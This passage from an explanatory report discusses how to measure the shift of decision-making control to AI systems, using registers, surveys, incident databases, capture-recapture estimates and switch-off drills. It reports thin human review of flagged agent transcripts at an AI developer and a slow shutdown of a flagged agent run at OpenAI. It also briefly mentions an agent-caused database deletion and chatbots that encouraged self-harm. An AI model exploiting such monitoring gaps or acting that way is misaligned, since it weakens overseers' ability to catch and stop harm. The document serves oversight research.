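Confidential filing also works only if the regulator reads the records, and the public cannot tell whether it does. That is a serious weakness when the government itself runs the system, as with Robodebt. For decisions about individuals, the decision, the supplier, the mode and the way to reverse a mistake should be public. These details would give an attacker little help, and the people affected need them to challenge a decision.

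These fields are useful only if organisations fill them in carefully, which some platforms fail to do in the EU's moderation database. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It wants them to name a reviewer with defined authority, specify what triggers an intervention, and record what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

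False answers are harder to give when an auditor can check them, so the template should ask "When did staff last stop the system, and how long did it take?" rather than just "Can staff stop the system?" An auditor can compare the date and duration with the log. The template should also separate "no" from "don't know", as the AI Agent Index does by marking confirmed absences differently from missing information. Regulators could then punish false answers without punishing organisations that admit they don't know, and could publish how many organisations have never measured whether their reviewers catch mistakes.

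## How can changes in control be tracked over time?

A completed record describes a system on one date. Comparing it with a later record shows whether the system has gained control, but only if people filled in both records the same way. National totals have the same problem, and they can change just because somebody reworded a question.

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about AI in any business function, which can include simple jobs like drafting emails. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of manufacturers using AI rose by 159% between the two versions, from about 5% to 12%. Among professional services firms it rose by 47%, from about 23% to 33%. Most of the additional firms had probably been using AI already.

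Adoption was also growing, and rose by 68% under the old wording in the year to September 2025. Under the new wording, it stayed between 17% and 20% of firms from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Each series is useful separately, but a chart that joined them would overstate growth, because part of the increase would come from the change in wording.

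### Keeping a series comparable

The usual solution is to run the old and new versions side by side for a while. *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns* (van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam, 2017) describes what happened when Statistics Netherlands redesigned its crime survey in the mid-2000s and couldn't afford to do this. The estimated number of offences rose sharply just as the government was trying to reduce crime, and statisticians had to use a model to work out how much of the rise was real. For the next redesign, in 2008, the office gave the new version to about 6,500 people while 19,000 answered the old one.

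When a definition changes, figures from a register are easier to link across the change than figures from a survey, because staff can classify the same entries under both definitions without asking anyone new questions. *The evidence paradox* (Dixon, Travers and Hood, 2015) recommends calculating a measure under both the old and new definitions for several overlapping years. Some participants at a seminar described in the paper objected that definitions change too often for this to be practical. Dixon, Travers and Hood replied that in that case nobody should present the figures as a series.

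Asking the same organisations each time also helps. Suppose 100 firms answer a survey in 2026, and 30 of them let AI act alone somewhere. In 2028 the same 100 firms give the same answers, but 50 firms that skipped the first survey also respond, and 30 of those let AI act alone. The share rises from 30% to 40%, although nothing has changed at any firm that answered twice. A survey should therefore report the change among repeat respondents separately. It still needs new respondents to cover companies founded since the first round. The Census Bureau replaces its whole sample every year, so its survey tracks the national total better than it tracks individual firms.

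### What a rise in entries consists of

Suppose a government's AI register grows from 300 entries to 480 in a year, a rise of 60%. During the year, the government also widened its definition of AI. Permanent identifiers and start dates make it possible to split the increase:

| Reason for the change | Entries |
|---|---|
| Systems that started this year | +80 |
| Older systems reported for the first time | +70 |
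| Older programs that count as AI only under the new definition | +50 |
| Systems listed again under a new name | +10 |
| Old names of those same systems | −10 |
| Systems that agencies switched off | −20 |
| Total | +180 |

Only the 80 new systems and the 20 retired ones are real changes, a net increase of 60. Under the new definition, the government already had 420 systems at the start of the year (300 listed, 70 unreported and 50 that didn't yet count), so the increase is 14%. Under the old definition, it had 370, so the increase is 16%. Without start dates, the 70 late reports would look like new systems, as NASA's research projects did.

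Even the 14% figure doesn't measure control. Of the 80 new systems, perhaps 40 only give advice, 25 replaced older software, and 15 took over decisions from people. Another 12 systems already on the register may have moved from advising to acting alone. In that case, people handed over decisions to 27 systems, and the count of new systems misses 12 of them. Finding those 12 requires a register that records each system's mode every year and keeps the old entries.

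### Five sources compared

No single source covers both new systems and changes in how people use existing ones.

| Source | What it detects | Delay | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated surveys | How widely organisations use AI, and what they believe it does | Two weeks to two years | Firms that don't answer or misunderstand their own systems |
| Registers | New and retired systems, and changes of mode if there is a field for it | Up to a year, or longer if agencies file late | Unlisted systems, and less careful review of listed ones |
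| Usage logs | Volume, overrides, review times and changed limits | Seconds to days, for whoever holds the logs | Work done elsewhere, and whether reviewers were paying attention |
| Incident reports | Failures, including those of systems missing from registers | Days to years | Systems that work, and failures nobody notices |
| On-site audits | Whether reviewers catch errors and fallbacks work | Months or years between visits | Places nobody visits, and behaviour on ordinary days |

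Usage logs are the best source for gradual changes, but outsiders rarely see them. Financial authorities mostly rely on surveys. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that fewer than half of the authorities that answered its questionnaire collect monitoring data every year, and none do so more often. If a regulator surveys banks every two years and a bank hands its lending to a model a month after one survey, the regulator may not learn of the change until the next survey, almost two years later.

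### Why incidents don't measure control

Two of the main public databases of AI failures draw on news reports. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news stories and includes hazards that haven't yet caused harm. The AI Incident Database collects reports that people submit. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters, one of them listed as "Anonymous", had supplied over 70% of that database's incidents. Its incident count could therefore fall because one frequent submitter stopped contributing for a while.

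Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things:

reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported.

If use doubles, harm per use falls by a quarter and the share of incidents reported doubles, the number of reported incidents triples even though each use has become safer. Entries also vary in how many cases they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024, covering two cases. The 12 entries for 2025 covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases, because some entries described many people.

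To make such records more consistent for agents, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) merged 602 candidate reports into 487 records with permanent identifiers, and separated real harm from demonstrations by researchers. Among the records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 54% of those about fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% of those about agents that needed approval. This difference is not strong evidence for requiring approval, because nearly all the records about agents that needed approval came from researchers demonstrating or disclosing flaws, which rarely involves a victim. The registry also has no figures on how many agents of each type people use, so it can't show which type fails more often.

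Few laws require anyone to report AI incidents. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the general-purpose models with the greatest potential risks, but doesn't require authorities to publish them. The requirement for high-risk systems probably won't have much effect until the Act's postponed rules start. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to a handful of leading developers and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. Mengesha and colleagues found no other AI-specific reporting requirement as of May 2026, although the American requirement to report automated-driving crashes arguably counts as one. These laws and rules probably wouldn't have required anyone to report the deletion of the database at PocketOS.

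Better laws would produce a better count of failures, but that count would still leave out a model that decides every loan at a large bank without making a newsworthy mistake. The number of reported incidents could even fall as people give up control, because reviewers can't report errors they no longer catch.

### Estimating what two lists miss

Registers and investigations both miss systems, but the overlap between them gives a rough idea of how many. Suppose a register lists 200 AI systems, and journalists find 150 by sending information requests to government agencies. Of those 150, 60 are also on the register, so the register includes 40% of the systems that the requests found. If it also includes 40% of all systems, the total is 200/0.4, or equivalently

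200 × 150 / 60 = 500.

The two lists together contain 290 different systems: 140 only on the register, 90 only from the requests, and 60 on both. That leaves 210 on neither list, which can also be calculated directly as 140 × 90 / 60. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* used the same formula to estimate how many deaths were missing from both official and church records.

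Chance also affects the result. The adjusted formula for small samples in *Hepatitis A surveillance* gives an estimate of about 497 systems, with a 95% range from 417 to 576. That range assumes the method's other conditions hold.

The most important condition is independence, meaning that a system's presence on one list doesn't make it more or less likely to be on the other. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* also lists a fixed population, reliable matching, and an equal chance for every case to appear on a given list. AI systems probably fail the last of these, because a well-known fraud model is more likely than an obscure scheduling tool to be both registered and mentioned in reply to a request. Here is how that could happen with the same two lists:

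| | Well-known systems | Obscure systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually in use | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| On the register | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Found by requests | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| On both lists | 48 | 12 | 60 |

The lists have the same totals as before, but there are really 1,000 systems, twice the estimate. Well-known systems inflate the overlap, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct counts, 100 and 900. Researchers could group systems by agency or by how much press coverage they have had, though some differences would remain within each group.

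The estimate can also be too high. If the journalists deliberately ask about systems missing from the register, the overlap will be too small. If they fail to match 15 of the 60 shared systems because agencies use different names for them, the estimate rises to 667. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* warns that researchers can't directly test whether two sources are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources.

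The method suits registers and information requests better than incident databases, which often rely on the same news stories. Kumar and colleagues say the overlap between their sources can't show how many events nobody disclosed. Thoroughly inspecting a random sample of agencies would give a more reliable estimate than comparing lists, but would cost more.

### Signs that advice is turning into control

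A system can gain control without any change to its entry in a register. Suppose a lender's credit model formally acts after approval for three years running:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per review | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | 30 | 22 | 11 |
| Largest loan the model can propose | £10,000 | £25,000 | £50,000 |
| Staff able to assess a loan without the model | 12 | 7 | 3 |
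| Months since the last test of the fallback | 2 | 14 | 26 |

Some of these changes could be harmless by themselves. Reviews may be shorter because the lender put all the documents on one screen, and managers may have raised the limit because the model had performed well. The fall in errors caught is harder to explain away. A drop from 30 to 22 could be due to chance, but a drop to 11 almost certainly isn't, as long as the planted errors were equally difficult each year. By 2028 the staff approve most of the model's mistakes, and few of them could do the work without it.

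*The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) instead proposes tracking a single number, the share of decisions made with meaningful human review or a chance to override or contest them. This number depends on which reviews count as meaningful. The lender would score 1 if it counted every approval as meaningful. If an auditor rejected the 70% of reviews that took less than a minute, the lender might score 0.3.

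The shift of control to AI systems may be furthest along at AI developers. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, published by the testing organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) use Anthropic's figures to estimate how much of its agents' work people review for safety. On the company's most-used internal platform, software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people look at about 50, or about one in every one or two million of all the platform's transcripts. The estimate doesn't count engineers who check their own agents' work, so people may review more than this.

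Pistillo and colleagues suggest hiding flaws in agents' work and measuring how many get past both the monitoring software and the human reviewers. They found no published test of the human reviewers, although Apollo has tested the software. They would also measure the time from an agent's action until someone fixes the problem. In one incident at OpenAI, software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another 2.5 hours to stop the run. Measuring only the time until the review began would have left out most of the delay.

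A sudden rise in flags can also overwhelm reviewers. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks. A company would presumably bring in more reviewers in an emergency, but nobody knows how many of its staff could do the job well until it tries.

### Switch-off drills

In a switch-off drill, an organisation turns off an AI system on purpose and sees whether people or simpler software can do its work. The lender could start by sending 5% of one day's applications to staff who can't see the model's output. If that goes well, it could switch the model off for a whole day. It would record:

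- how long it took to stop the model, including the time spent finding someone with the authority to do it
- how many applications staff decided, and how many were waiting at the end
- how many mistakes they made, according to a second review
- how long it took to return to normal.

The second review matters because staff can clear a queue quickly by approving everyone. The staff should also assess the loans themselves, since a manager's estimate of how many they could handle is only an opinion.

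A short or announced drill may make the fallback look better than it is. People can work late for one day but not for a month, and a manager who knows the date can cancel leave to have more staff on hand. Some drills should be unannounced, and some should last long enough for a backlog to build up. If a mistake could injure someone, it is safer to use a simulator, or to let the system keep running while staff make the same decisions separately.

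Accidental outages can reveal who relies on an AI system without the need for a planned test. The Financial Stability Board cites research that found links between ChatGPT outages and changes in trading volume, price volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices. Some investors were apparently relying on a chatbot that probably isn't in any register of trading systems. These links don't show whether ChatGPT was choosing their trades or only summarising the news for them.

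### Who could do the monitoring?

Statistical offices are best placed to produce national figures, because they can survey a representative sample of all businesses. For *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the Census Bureau added questions about business functions and workers' tasks to its survey between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by number of employees. But the accuracy of these figures depends on what respondents know. In late 2025, about 10% of the Bureau's respondents said they didn't know whether their business used AI.

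Regulators can see more at each firm because many can demand logs and send inspectors. The Financial Stability Board suggests that regulators track the degree of automated decision-making and the autonomy of models in important markets. Most of the authorities it surveyed plan to collect more data, but they cite the cost of doing so. Financial regulators also can't see what happens in hospitals or warehouses, and they have no authority over some AI suppliers.

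AI security institutes have technical staff and can look across industries. The UK institute counted agent tools as part of a trial with the government's financial authorities, in which Stein tracked tools for making payments. This method can give early warning when a new type of tool spreads, but it measures how often tools are downloaded rather than how often agents call them.

Developers can see the calls, often within seconds, but may not see a customer's later review. They also choose what to publish. Pistillo and colleagues want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set a common standard for reporting how much of their research AI companies hand over to agents. It would include tests with hidden flaws, the computing power that agents can allocate on their own, and a list of decisions reserved for people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*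 (2026) similarly proposes surveying companies about AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model.

Apollo could gain work from a rule that requires outside testing, but the case for the rule doesn't depend on trusting Apollo. Pistillo and colleagues note that the published version of the most extensive independent assessment of an AI company so far left out most of the decisive evidence. The assessors also dropped a planned check of how much computing power the company devoted to safety. Without a legal right to see the logs, an outside auditor can check only what the company agrees to show.

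A common standard for AI companies would still miss most of the lenders, employers and agencies that use their products. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) note in *The Agentic Economy* that comparable worldwide data on delegated tasks and human overrides don't yet exist. Statistical offices could start cheaply by adding one question to surveys they already run: "Does any AI system's output take effect in your organisation without a person approving it first?" Regulators could then inspect a random sample of the organisations that answered no.
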